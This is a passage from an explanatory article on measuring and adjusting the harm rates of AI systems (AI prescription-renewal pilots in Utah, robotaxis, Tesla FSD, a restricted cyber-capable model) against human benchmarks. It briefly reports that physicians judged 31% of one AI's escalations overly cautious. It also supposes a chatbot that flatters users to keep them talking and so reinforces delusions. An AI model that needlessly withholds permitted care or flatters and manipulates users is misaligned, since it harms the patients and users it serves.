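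- **Existing prescription:** the patient verifies their identity and photographs the label or bottle of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI cannot start a treatment or change a dose.
- **Listed drug:** the drug must be one of about 190. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables, among others.
- **Pharmacy records:** if they show a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
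- **Medical questions:** the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and passes complicated or worrying cases to a physician.

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time, and either the first or a second physician agreed 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that is about 66 renewals the first physician accepted, 6 the first physician questioned, 19 justified escalations and 9 overly cautious ones.

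These rates measure agreement, not harm. After about three months, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. But a licensed clinician had to authorize every prescription in this phase, so that record reflects the clinicians' checks as well as the AI's performance. The phase was also designed to cover only 250 patients. Even if the AI's renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 250 would be seriously harmed.

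The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a problem it hadn't asked about. In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The state has since begun an independent review.

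#### Patients outside the results

The pilot has no data on people whose drugs are not on the list, such as patients who inject insulin. It has partial data on the 28% of requests that the AI escalated. Physicians judged whether each escalation was necessary, but nobody learned whether the AI would have decided well by itself. Doctronic could find out by having the AI record a provisional decision before it hands over a case.

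Patients also choose whether to use the service. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that an "unknown self-selection bias in users" is one reason nobody can yet be confident about the safety of AI renewals. People who are comfortable renewing a prescription online may be healthier than average, but the service may also attract some of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider and whose conditions nobody is monitoring. The state plans to collect results for specific patient groups later.

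The drug list keeps changing. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and sending any worrying answer to a physician. A later state presentation, *Healthcare AI*, lists one drug as removed. Suppose 1% of renewals are for a drug that harms 40 patients per 10,000 renewals, and all other renewals harm 1 per 10,000. Dropping that drug might make patients better off, and it would cut the crude harm rate by 28%, from 1.39 to 1 per 10,000, even though the AI would be no better at deciding on renewals.

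Doctronic's executives eventually want to loosen the AI's limits. They told Fierce Healthcare that they could adjust it to approve more of the requests it now escalates, and that they hope to add injectables. Either change would give the AI harder cases, so its harm rate per renewal could rise even if its judgment got no worse. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of such "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

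A fair benchmark would be the harm rate when physicians renew the same drugs for patients who pass the same checks. The memorandum doesn't give this rate. It compares the AI with other ways of getting a refill, such as emergency departments and pharmacies, which often lack full medical records too. But it concedes that these settings are not equivalent, partly because emergency doctors can examine the patient in person.

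#### Stricter screening for psychiatric patients

Legion Health, a virtual psychiatry clinic, has state approval for a narrower Utah pilot. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pilot was still only planned on December 2, 2026. PYMNTS reports in *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* that patients must be stable on an existing treatment and have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the AI may not renew controlled substances or antipsychotics, and must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

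A recent stay in a psychiatric hospital is a strong predictor of suicide, so Legion's patients should have a lower suicide rate than psychiatric patients in general even if the AI has no effect. Comparing the two groups would be very unfair to ordinary psychiatrists.

The handover rule can also mislead analysts, because it depends on what the AI detects during the conversation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients who request a refill are suicidal. The AI detects 90 of them and hands them to a clinician, but misses the other 10 and renews their prescriptions. An analyst who looked only at completed renewals would find that the AI had missed every suicidal patient in the data. The detection rate should be calculated over all 100 suicidal patients who requested a refill, which gives 90%.

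Legion's AI must also agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's first-reviewer figure of 91% would fall short. However, according to the state's presentation, Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians reviewing Legion's cases disagreed as often as Doctronic's reviewers did, even an excellent physician could not reach 98%. To meet the thresholds, Legion's patients would have to be much easier to assess. That is plausible given Legion's rules, but then the two companies' agreement rates would not be comparable.

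Utah approved three more health AI pilots in October, so it may soon have more such records to compare (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Models that only vetted organizations can use

Anthropic selected users even more strictly when it released its AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it was concerned that the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. It gave access to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix security flaws, according to Fortune (2026). In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations.

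A low rate of misuse among these partners would be good evidence that the restricted program is safe as Anthropic runs it. It would be very weak evidence about open release. If $m$ is the share of open users who want to attack someone, $r_v$ the harm rate among well-meaning users and $r_a$ the rate among attackers, the harm rate under open release is

$$R_{\text{open}} = (1-m)\,r_v + m\,r_a$$

Data from use by vetted partners can at best estimate $r_v$, because the vetting is meant to make $m$ zero. Suppose open release brought in 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them was an attacker, and 5% of the attackers caused serious damage. Open release would then lead to 50 serious attacks, even if the partners had never caused one. Reweighting the partners' record could not predict that number, because the record contains no attackers to weight more heavily.

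This is a more severe problem than Waymo's cautious start in the Sunset. Human crash rates gave a reasonable idea of how much riskier the rest of San Francisco would be. But attackers look for the most capable model they can get, so their share of a model's users may depend on how good the model is at hacking.

The partners' work provides some information about how successful attackers could be. By June they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and an attacker with the same access could presumably have found many of them too. Hiring experts to try to misuse a model is a more direct way to learn about $r_a$, though it cannot measure $m$. Findings for attackers and typical users also differed in Doctronic's small pilot, where an outside team that tried to defeat the safeguards found potential vulnerabilities, while the state concluded that harm to typical users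 was unlikely.

### What an adjusted rate would need

No one appears to have published a harm rate for ChatGPT, Doctronic or Mythos Preview that is adjusted for users' prior risk. Producing one would require risk groups, a benchmark and a way to publish the counts without exposing anyone.

The operator would have to record each user's risk group before the use in question and keep it fixed afterward. This is fairly easy for prescriptions, where the drug, the patient's age and any recent hospital stay are already on file. A chatbot company could use the age group it assigned at the start of the month and the content of the opening message. The opening message comes before any reply in that conversation, although earlier conversations may have influenced it.

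The benchmark should come from people similar to the users. For a chatbot, this could mean people of the same age and psychiatric history who don't use one. But those who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may have nobody else to talk to, which would raise their risk. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot is easier. A company could randomly assign users to the old or new version for a few weeks and count serious failures in each risk group. That would show whether the new version is safer, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

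A company can publish the results without exposing anyone's conversations by releasing only the totals for each group and adding a small random error to each total. This technique, called *differential privacy*, makes it hard to tell whether any particular person is included. If the error is typically about 3, a count of 400 is still accurate to within about 1%, but a count of 4 is almost useless. The company would therefore need to combine small groups and rare harms or count them over longer periods.

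Indirect standardization would expose even less data, because it doesn't require the risk group of each person harmed. A health agency could apply its own benchmark rates to the number of users in each group, but it couldn't tell whether most of the people harmed were teenagers or people already in crisis.

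## Missing conditions, unmeasured differences and rare events

An adjusted harm rate can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The system may never have operated in some of the conditions, uses in the same stratum may differ in ways nobody recorded, or too few harms may have occurred to measure a rate. A larger fleet will eventually solve the last problem, but driving more miles on the same streets won't solve the other two.

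### Conditions with no data

Direct standardization needs a harm rate for every stratum in the common mix. Inverse probability weighting counted each of system A's 1 million hard uses seven times, so that they also represented B's 6 million. If A had handled only 10,000 hard uses, each would have counted about 600 times. If it had handled none, the weight would be 6 million divided by zero, and no other weighting would help because A would have no hard uses to weight.

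Analysts who simply skip the empty stratum can get the comparison backwards, as Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, show with two invented hospitals:

| | Children | Adults | Elderly | Directly standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients nationally | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
| Hospital 1: deaths per 100 admissions | 20 | 10 | 20 | **15** |
| Hospital 2: deaths per 100 admissions | none admitted | 12 | 24 | **12** |

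Hospital 2's death rate is 20% higher than Hospital 1's for both groups it treats, but its standardized rate is 20% lower because the children it doesn't treat add nothing to its total. Rescaling the weights for its two groups to add up to 100% raises its rate to 16, which is only 7% higher than Hospital 1's. Comparing the hospitals on adults and elderly patients alone gives 13.3 and 16, the correct 20% difference, but doesn't show what Hospital 2's death rate for children would be.

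Empty strata are normal when there are many conditions. Nicholl and colleagues studied about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals in 2007–08, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of diagnosis, age, sex and other factors. Every hospital lacked patients in some combinations, and the combinations a hospital lacked often accounted for more than a fifth of admissions nationally. Some gaps arise by chance, because a hospital may see no cases of a rare disease in a given year. Others are deliberate, as when a hospital doesn't treat children. Another year of data can fill the chance gaps but not the deliberate ones, which include most of an AI operator's exclusions.

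An analyst can still work out how bad the missing conditions would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose snow accounts for 5% of human miles in a city, people have 4 crashes per million miles overall, and a fleet that stays off the road in snow has 1 per million miles in other conditions. If the fleet's rate in snow were $x$, its rate on the human mix would be $0.95 + 0.05x$, which exceeds 4 only if $x$ is more than 61. That seems unlikely, so the fleet is probably safer overall even though nobody has tested it in snow. If snow accounted for 30% of human miles, though, $x$ would only have to exceed 11.

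### Grouping uses by predicted risk

Nicholl and colleagues propose *direct risk standardization* to deal with empty strata. They fit one statistical model to the patients from all the hospitals and use it to predict each patient's risk of death. They then sort the patients into 10 or 20 risk groups, with roughly equal numbers of deaths in each, and calculate every hospital's death rate in each group. They average those rates using the same weights for every hospital. Even if a hospital has no patients with a particular combination of age and diagnosis, it will nearly always have some at each level of risk.

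Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under ordinary direct standardization with rescaled weights were not among the worst 40 under the new method. The new results were very close to the hospitals' observed-to-expected ratios, probably because these hospitals did fairly similar work. Increasing the number of groups from 10 to 25 made little difference to the hospitals' ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, compared with 0.980 between the rankings with five and 25 groups.

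Direct risk standardization assumes that patients with the same predicted risk are interchangeable. That is fairly plausible for hospitals, where a team that does well with frail patients having planned surgery may also do well with younger emergency patients who are just as likely to die. It is much less plausible for AI if the predicted risks come from human data. Suppose people crash 8 times per million miles both in snow and downtown after midnight, so the two conditions fall into the same risk group. A self-driving fleet has 2 crashes per million miles downtown after midnight, when many human drivers are drunk or tired, and has never driven in snow. The method would use 2 for the whole group. If the fleet's true rate in snow were 20, and snow made up half the group, the right figure would be 11.

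Direct risk standardization therefore works well when gaps in the data arise by chance, such as when a fleet happens to have driven very little in a quiet neighborhood, but when an operator has deliberately avoided a condition, the method fills the gap with an assumption.

### Borrowing data from similar cities

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet drives its first mile in a new city, so it cannot wait for the missing data. The insurance model from Jang, whose crash counts and mileage estimates appeared earlier, estimates a new city's crash rate from cities with similar driving conditions. Its basic equation is

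$$\log(\text{crash rate}) = \text{baseline} + \text{recorded conditions} + \text{city effect} + \text{software effect}$$

A smaller term also lets a software version perform differently in different cities. The city effect is how much higher or lower a city's crash rate is than its recorded conditions predict. Jang's main idea is that similar cities should have similar city effects.

To measure how similar cities are, Jang divided seven of them into 5,239 cells, each about 460 meters across. A small neural network then learned to place cells with similar human crash rates close together, using data on roads, population, land use and past fatal crashes. Each city's position is the average of its cells' positions, and the distance between two cities gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, and Boston and San Francisco score 0.87.

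Jang also calculated a simpler estimate that insurers have used for decades, a weighted average of a city's own crash rate and the average rate for all cities, which is 5.59 crashes per million miles. The weight on the city's own rate, called its *credibility*, rises with the amount of data. Austin's rate was 10.15, but it had only about 7 million miles of data, so its credibility is 0.115 and its estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. Phoenix had 47 million miles and a credibility of 0.455, which raises its estimate from its own rate of 2.90 to 4.37.

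For three cities outside the data, the full model gives these crash rates per million miles:

| City | Most similar city with data | Similarity | Median prediction | 95% range | With the main software effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 | about 7.2 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.35 | about 4.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 | about 6.0 |

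The median predictions are hard to believe because all three are less than half of Phoenix's 2.90, the lowest rate in the four cities with data. They are probably this low because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the software effect. One software version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and its estimated effect multiplies the crash rate by about 6. The last column is a new, rough calculation that includes this factor, and its figures fall within the range of the four cities. With the software effect left out, Jang treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as a bad start, but that rate would be about the same as Phoenix's.

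The similarity scores have also not yet improved any predictions. Jang tested the model by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Using one crash rate for every city scored −133.2 (closer to zero is better). Letting cities differ without regard to similarity scored −28.2, and adding the learned similarity scored −30.2. Four cities are too few to settle whether the learned similarity helps. In simulations, Jang found that an analyst would need about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of seeing it beat a simpler measure. Jang assumed in those simulations that the similarity scores were right, so the result is an estimate of how much data a test would need, not evidence that the scores would pass it.

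Jang acknowledges that a measure based on human crashes may miss risks specific to automation, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Snow is an even clearer example, because the model includes rain and fog but not snow, and the four cities with data get almost none. Boston's score of 0.87 therefore indicates that its streets resemble San Francisco's, but the fleet has no record in a Boston winter. An insurer would also need to replace the crash counts with liability claims, which are less than a tenth as common.

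### Hidden differences within a stratum

Even when both the AI and people have worked in every stratum, the AI's uses may be easier in some way that nobody recorded. A formula from the statistician Schlesselman, which Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, discuss, gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose a hidden factor, such as fog, multiplies the risk of harm by $g$ for both the AI and people. It is present in a share $p_{\text{AI}}$ of the AI's uses and a share $p_{\text{human}}$ of people's. Then

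$$\frac{\text{apparent rate ratio}}{\text{true rate ratio}} = \frac{1 + (g-1)\,p_{\text{AI}}}{1 + (g-1)\,p_{\text{human}}}$$

where the rate ratio is the AI's harm rate divided by the human rate. If the factor triples risk and is present in 20% of human use but only 5% of AI use, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.05}{1 + 2 \times 0.20} = \frac{1.10}{1.40} \approx 0.79$$

An AI system that is as safe as people would therefore look 21% safer. If the shares were reversed, it would look 27% more dangerous.

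If operators kept the AI away from the factor entirely, the error would rise only to 29%, because the factor is present in only a fifth of human use. A factor present in 20% of human driving and never in Waymo's would have to multiply risk by about 24 to explain Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Several moderate factors can distort a comparison more than one. If two independent factors each tripled risk and had the same 20% and 5% shares, their errors would multiply and make the AI look 38% safer. With three, it would look 51% safer. People who use driver assistance may well avoid rain, heavy traffic and awkward junctions all at once, so it isn't enough to show that no single factor could explain a result.

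### E-values

The formula requires guesses about how common the hidden factor is. Ding and VanderWeele derived a limit that doesn't. If a factor is at most $a$ times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies risk by at most $b$, it can distort the rate ratio by a factor of at most

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

This holds for any kind of hidden factor, including several factors together if $a$ and $b$ describe their combined strength.

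VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this limit into a single number, the *E-value*. It is the smallest value that $a$ and $b$ could both have if the hidden factor explained the whole result. For a rate ratio below 1, let $Q$ be 1 divided by the ratio. Then

$$\text{E-value} = Q + \sqrt{Q(Q-1)}$$

For a rate ratio of 0.60, $Q$ is 1.67 and the E-value is 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67), or about 2.7. For a ratio of 0.31, $Q$ is 3.23 and the E-value is about 5.9. The higher the E-value, the stronger a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. In one early study, smokers died of lung cancer 10.73 times as often as nonsmokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. The E-value for that result is about 21, so to explain it, the gene would have to be 21 times as common among smokers and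 raise the risk of lung cancer 21-fold. If either effect were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the 95% interval closest to 1, since the estimate itself may be partly luck. Researchers often leave this out. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* cites a review in which 33 of 87 articles gave an E-value only for the estimate. The ratios of 0.60 and 0.31 match Tesla's figures for FSD on local access roads and arterials. The upper limits below are new, approximate calculations based on the 45 and 30 FSD crashes that Tesla's mileage figures imply:

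| Road class | Rate ratio | E-value | Upper 95% limit | E-value for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local access | 0.60 | **2.7** | 0.80 | **1.8** |
| Arterial | 0.31 | **5.9** | 0.45 | **3.9** |

The result for arterials is much harder to explain by hidden factors than the result for local roads. But an E-value measures how strong the factors that analysts haven't adjusted for would have to be to explain a result away. Tesla adjusted only for road class, so those factors still include weather, traffic and time of day, and an E-value of 2.7 is less reassuring than it would be if Tesla had adjusted for them too.

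#### When an E-value misleads

MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, object that the E-value itself relies on an extreme assumption, that the hidden factor is present in 100% of one group. For local roads, this means a factor present in every manual mile and 37% of FSD miles, which does not describe rain or sun glare.

A factor as strong as the E-value explains much less of the difference when it is present in a realistic share of miles. If it were present in 20% of manual miles and 7.4% of FSD miles (a ratio of 2.7) and multiplied risk by 2.7, it alone would make FSD look 16% safer, not 40%. To explain the full 40% with those shares, the factor would have to multiply risk by almost 10.

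Driving after midnight is a good test because its share of human driving is known. In the counties where Waymo operates, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are up to about six times the average, far above the E-value of 2.7. But those hours account for only 1.5% of human driving. If Tesla owners also did 1.5% of their driving in those hours and never used FSD for it, that would make FSD look only about 7% safer.

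MacLehose and colleagues conclude that E-values are unnecessary, and may mislead, when researchers already know which unmeasured factor worries them. They recommend putting plausible numbers for that factor into the full formula instead. With AI, the factor is usually known, since critics can name the weather, the traffic or the users' state of mind. An E-value is most useful as a quick screen. A very high one makes it hard to blame a result on unmeasured factors, while a low one is a reason to do the fuller calculation.

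### Few harms

Chance affects an adjusted rate more than a crude one if most of the harms come from conditions that count for little in the common mix. System A had 28 harms in 10 million uses, 18 of them in 9 million easy uses and 10 in 1 million hard ones. If harms occur independently, a count of $d$ harms has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d}$, so A's crude rate of 2.8 per million has a standard error of √28/10, or 0.53. For the directly standardized rate, with $s_i$ as stratum $i$'s share of the common mix, the formula is

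$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\frac{d_i}{n_i^2}} = \sqrt{0.6^2 \times \frac{18}{9^2} + 0.4^2 \times \frac{10}{1^2}} = \sqrt{0.08 + 1.60} \approx 1.30$$

The 10 harms under hard conditions contribute 95% of the total under the square root, so A's adjusted rate of 5.2 is only about as precise as a crude rate based on 16 harms.

A's harm rate is much less certain after adjustment than the crude figures suggest. A rough 95% interval for the crude rate is 1.8 to 3.8 per million, well below the human rate of 7.2. The interval for the adjusted rate is 2.7 to 7.7, so A might be no safer than people on the human mix of work. B's adjusted rate is 4.1, with a standard error of 0.59, which is 1.1 lower than A's. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4, so these data do not show which system is safer.

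A's operator could make the adjusted rate more precise by splitting the same 10 million uses evenly between easy and hard conditions. The standard error would fall from 1.30 to about 0.68. But A would be expected to cause 60 harms instead of 28, because five times as many of its uses would be in hard conditions. Measuring a system's harm rate in dangerous conditions requires using it there, so an operator may have good reasons to accept an imprecise estimate.

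Health statisticians do not publish rates based on very few events. Under its standards for data up to 2022, the CDC, the US public health agency, withholds a crude or age-specific death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. At 20 deaths, the standard error is about 22% of the rate. The *phe_dsr* function in PHEindicatormethods, a software package for English public health statistics, does not calculate a directly standardized rate from fewer than 10 events. With 28 events in total, A would pass both tests, even though its adjusted rate depends mostly on 10 of them. Requiring a minimum number of events in each heavily weighted stratum would be a better safeguard.

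### No harms at all

If A had caused no harm in its million hard uses, the formula above would treat its rate there as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a better rule. After zero events in $n$ operations, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about $3/n$, as long as $n$ is more than 30. The 3 comes from asking how high the risk $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of no events:

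$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A's harm rate in hard conditions could then be as high as 3 per million. If none of the 250 patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot were seriously harmed, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 3/250, or 12 per 1,000.

Hammad and colleagues note that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age and sex. Each subgroup has fewer uses than the whole, so a record with no harms gives a higher upper limit on its harm rate. A system with no harms in a million uses has an upper limit of 3 per million overall, but if the uses are spread evenly over 100 subgroups, the limit in each is 300 per million.

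A record with no harms also applies only to the uses that produced it. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that was short of beds with heart monitors and moved low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, there were no cardiac arrests. The rule gives an upper limit of 3%, but only for patients whom doctors had judged to be at low risk. The limit for high-risk patients is unknown because the group included none.

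The count of zero must also be reliable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A chatbot company that learns of harm only from complaints could record zero harms for a long time because injured users didn't complain.

### How finely to divide the data

Finer strata reduce bias but leave fewer harms in each. If A's hard uses were split into 10 equal strata with the same true rate, about four would have no harms by chance and would look perfectly safe.

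Whether adjustment is worthwhile therefore depends on how much data there is. Suppose A's true rates are 2 and 10 per million, so its true rate on the human mix is 5.2. The table gives the typical error of three estimates of that rate, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. A's work stays 90% easy throughout.

| A's total uses | Crude rate | Indirectly standardized rate | Directly standardized rate |
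|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.9 | **2.7** | 4.1 |
| 10 million | 2.5 | **1.3** | **1.3** |
| 100 million | 2.4 | 1.0 | **0.4** |

With 1 million uses, the direct method is the worst of the three, because the system would have only about one harm in hard conditions and that harm would largely determine the answer. With 100 million uses, the direct method is easily the best, while the crude rate has barely improved because almost all of its error is bias. The indirect method does well with little data because it doesn't estimate A's rate in each stratum separately. Westergaard, who compared Danish doctors with their neighbors, valued it for this reason. According to Keiding and Clayton, he wrote in 1901 that it could combine many small groups of observations without giving up the division by age or occupation.

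Insurers' credibility weights are another compromise. They give a stratum's own rate only as much weight as its data support, but this pulls unusual strata toward the average. If Austin's streets are almost twice as dangerous for Waymo's cars as the average, an estimate of 6.1 instead of 10.15 hides most of the extra danger until the fleet has driven many more miles there.

Westergaard's advice to keep dividing the data until the result stops changing works well with millions of deaths. With only a few dozen harms, the result will change at every division by chance alone. An analyst with so little data should choose a few strata before seeing the harms, using conditions that strongly affect the benchmark's harm rate. Otherwise, the analyst could too easily keep whichever division gives the preferred answer.

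## Which conditions to adjust for

Even with unlimited data, analysts would have to choose which conditions to adjust for, and people disagree about this for good reasons. An operator that keeps its system away from danger prevents harm, and adjusting for danger can deny it credit for doing so. But without the adjustment, a poor system can look good because it is used in easy conditions.

### The argument for adjusting

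The usual case for adjustment has two premises:

1. A fair comparison of operators should reflect only what each operator is responsible for.
2. Deployment conditions affect how much harm occurs.

The conclusion that analysts should remove the effect of the conditions follows only with a third premise, rarely stated, that operators are not responsible for their conditions. Roessler and colleagues assume something similar about hospitals when they argue that a hospital's mix of patients should not affect its score because the mix doesn't reflect the quality of its care. The assumption is reasonable for an emergency department, which treats whoever arrives, but often false for an AI operator, which decides where, when and for whom its system runs.

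Waymo's suspensions in bad weather are a good test. On November 18, 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it paused service again, this time before the next storm arrived. Waymo said it had decided "proactively" (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), but the mayor said Waymo had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026), so the city may have influenced the decision.

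Whoever decides to halt service in dangerous conditions deserves credit for any crashes that prevents, but the decision is not evidence of good software and may reflect a weakness in it. In May, Waymo halted service in several southern cities soon after recalling 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop for flooded lanes, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. An empty Waymo had just driven into a flooded road in Atlanta and gotten stuck.

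The first premise therefore leads to different adjustments for the company and its software. Waymo is responsible for suspending service in storms, so a comparison of companies should count the benefit, but a comparison of their software should exclude it because a company could suspend service just as easily with bad software.

### Harm displaced to other people

Suspending service also prevents less harm than the operator's own record suggests, because some riders will travel anyway. Suppose riders request 1 million miles of trips, 5% of them in storms. Robotaxis have 1 crash per million miles in dry weather, and human taxi drivers have 8 per million in storms. The table gives the expected number of crashes on all requested trips, for two possible robotaxi crash rates in storms.

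| What happens in storms | If robotaxis have 10 crashes per million miles in storms | If robotaxis have 6 crashes per million miles in storms |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis keep running | **1.45** | **1.25** |
| Robotaxis stop, and all riders take human taxis | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Robotaxis stop, and half the riders stay home | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Robotaxis stop, and all the riders stay home | 0.95 | 0.95 |

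Whenever the robotaxis stop for storms, the fleet's crude rate is 1 crash per million miles. In the middle column, stopping lowers the crude rate by 31%, but total crashes fall by only 7% if every rider takes a human taxi instead. In the last column, where robotaxis are safer than human drivers in storms, stopping lowers the crude rate by 20%, but total crashes rise by 8% if every rider switches.

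ABC News also reports that before the second November pause, San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Many riders probably stayed home, so the pause may have prevented more harm than a pause on an ordinary rainy evening would have.

Displaced work can also distort the benchmark. If human taxi drivers take the storm trips that robotaxis refuse, the drivers' crude crash rate rises, and the robotaxis look better by comparison. An analyst who wants to credit an operator for avoiding danger should therefore count the harm from every use people requested, including those the operator refused. This is difficult because a taxi company rarely knows what happened to the riders it turned away.

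### Matching the measure to the question

The table shows which question each measure from earlier sections answers, using systems A and B and the human mix of work. It also adds a question about refused uses.

| Question | Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system does better in the same conditions? | Stratum rates per million uses | 2 easy, 10 hard | 1.5 easy, 8 hard |
| Which does better on one common mix of work? | Directly standardized rate | 5.2 per million | 4.1 per million |
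| How much harm does the service cause as it runs today? | Crude rate and total harms | 2.8 per million, 28 harms | 5.4 per million, 54 harms |
| How does it compare with people doing the same work? | Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Does refusing some uses reduce harm overall? | Harm on all requested uses, including refused ones | Unknown | Unknown |

For the third question, a city council should look at total harm as well as the harm rate, because a service that doubles in size with the same harm rate causes twice as much harm.

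An operator can also get separate credit for choosing easy work. As calculated earlier, people would have had a third fewer harms than usual on A's easier mix. A's operator deserves credit for that reduction, except to the extent that the harder work went to someone else.

The conditions also limit what an operator can claim. Lin and colleagues argue that the range of conditions in which a system has worked is part of any claim about it, not just a qualification to mention afterward. For example, Waymo's driving record is much better evidence for "safer than human drivers outside storms" than for "safer than human drivers."

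### Effects of the system's own behavior

Analysts should normally adjust only for conditions that exist before the system acts. Suppose people on a certain street drive 90% of their miles at 30 mph, with 2 crashes per million miles, and the other 10% at 40 mph, with 6. Their overall rate is 2.4. A robotaxi that always drives at 40 mph and has 6 crashes per million miles is 2.5 times as dangerous as people on that street. An analyst who adjusted for speed would compare the robotaxi only with people driving at 40 mph and find no difference, which would hide the harm its speeding causes. The same adjustment would unfairly deny a cautious robotaxi credit for driving slowly.

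Conversation length raises the same problem for chatbots. A chatbot that flatters people may keep them talking, and a long conversation gives it more chances to reinforce a delusion. Suppose two chatbots each cause harm in 100 of every million long conversations and 5 of every million short ones. If 10% of the first chatbot's conversations are long, compared with 2% of the second's, their overall rates are 14.5 and 6.9 per million. Adjusting for length would make them look equally safe, although the first causes harm about twice as often.

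Adjusting for conversation length would be a mistake if the first chatbot's flattery made its conversations longer. But lonely people may write more to any chatbot, so length can partly reflect who the users are. Adjusting for the user's age and opening message is safer. If the company could assign users to the two chatbots at random, any clear difference in length would come from the chatbots.

Comparing crash rates at the same speed is still useful to engineers. If a fleet crashes more often than human drivers overall but no more often at any given speed, its speed is a likely cause, and slowing the cars down may help. However, this comparison should not replace the fleet's harm rate.

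### Route choice

A taxi's route is harder to classify than its speed. Like deployment conditions, the roads exist before the taxi arrives, but the software chooses among them, the operator decides which ones the taxi may use, and a regulator can bar it from some of them.

Waymo's access to freeways shows how these choices interact. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it improved how its software handled construction zones (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026). In November, California temporarily barred its driverless cars from freeways. ABC News reports that three cars had entered an active freeway construction zone and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they were trying to block the road. Waymo said none of these incidents involved a collision or an injury.

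Avoiding freeways can make a trip more dangerous even if the car drives well. Suppose a trip is 12 miles by freeway or 10 miles on surface streets. At the human rates for Phoenix given earlier (0.7 injury crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.95 on surface streets), people would have 8.4 injury crashes per million trips by freeway and 19.5 on surface streets. A robotaxi that cannot use the freeway but has half the human injury crash rate on surface streets would have 9.75. That is 50% fewer than people have on the same streets, but 16% more than people have when they take the freeway.

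A passenger should care about the comparison that keeps the start, destination and time the same but lets each driver choose the route. An engineer who wants to know how well the software handles surface streets needs a comparison with people driving on those streets. Waymo uses this second kind, so its figures leave out any extra risk from avoiding freeways. That risk is probably small for short trips within a city, where few people would use a freeway.

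Waymo didn't choose California's ban, but the state imposed it because of how the cars had driven, so the longer surface routes are partly a result of the system's own behavior. The case for adjusting would be stronger if a city had closed a bridge to all taxis because the bridge was too weak.

### What parents and officials want to know about schools

Education researchers have faced a similar problem with exam results, which depend on a school's teaching and also on its pupils and neighborhood. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, distinguish two effects that a school can have on a child:

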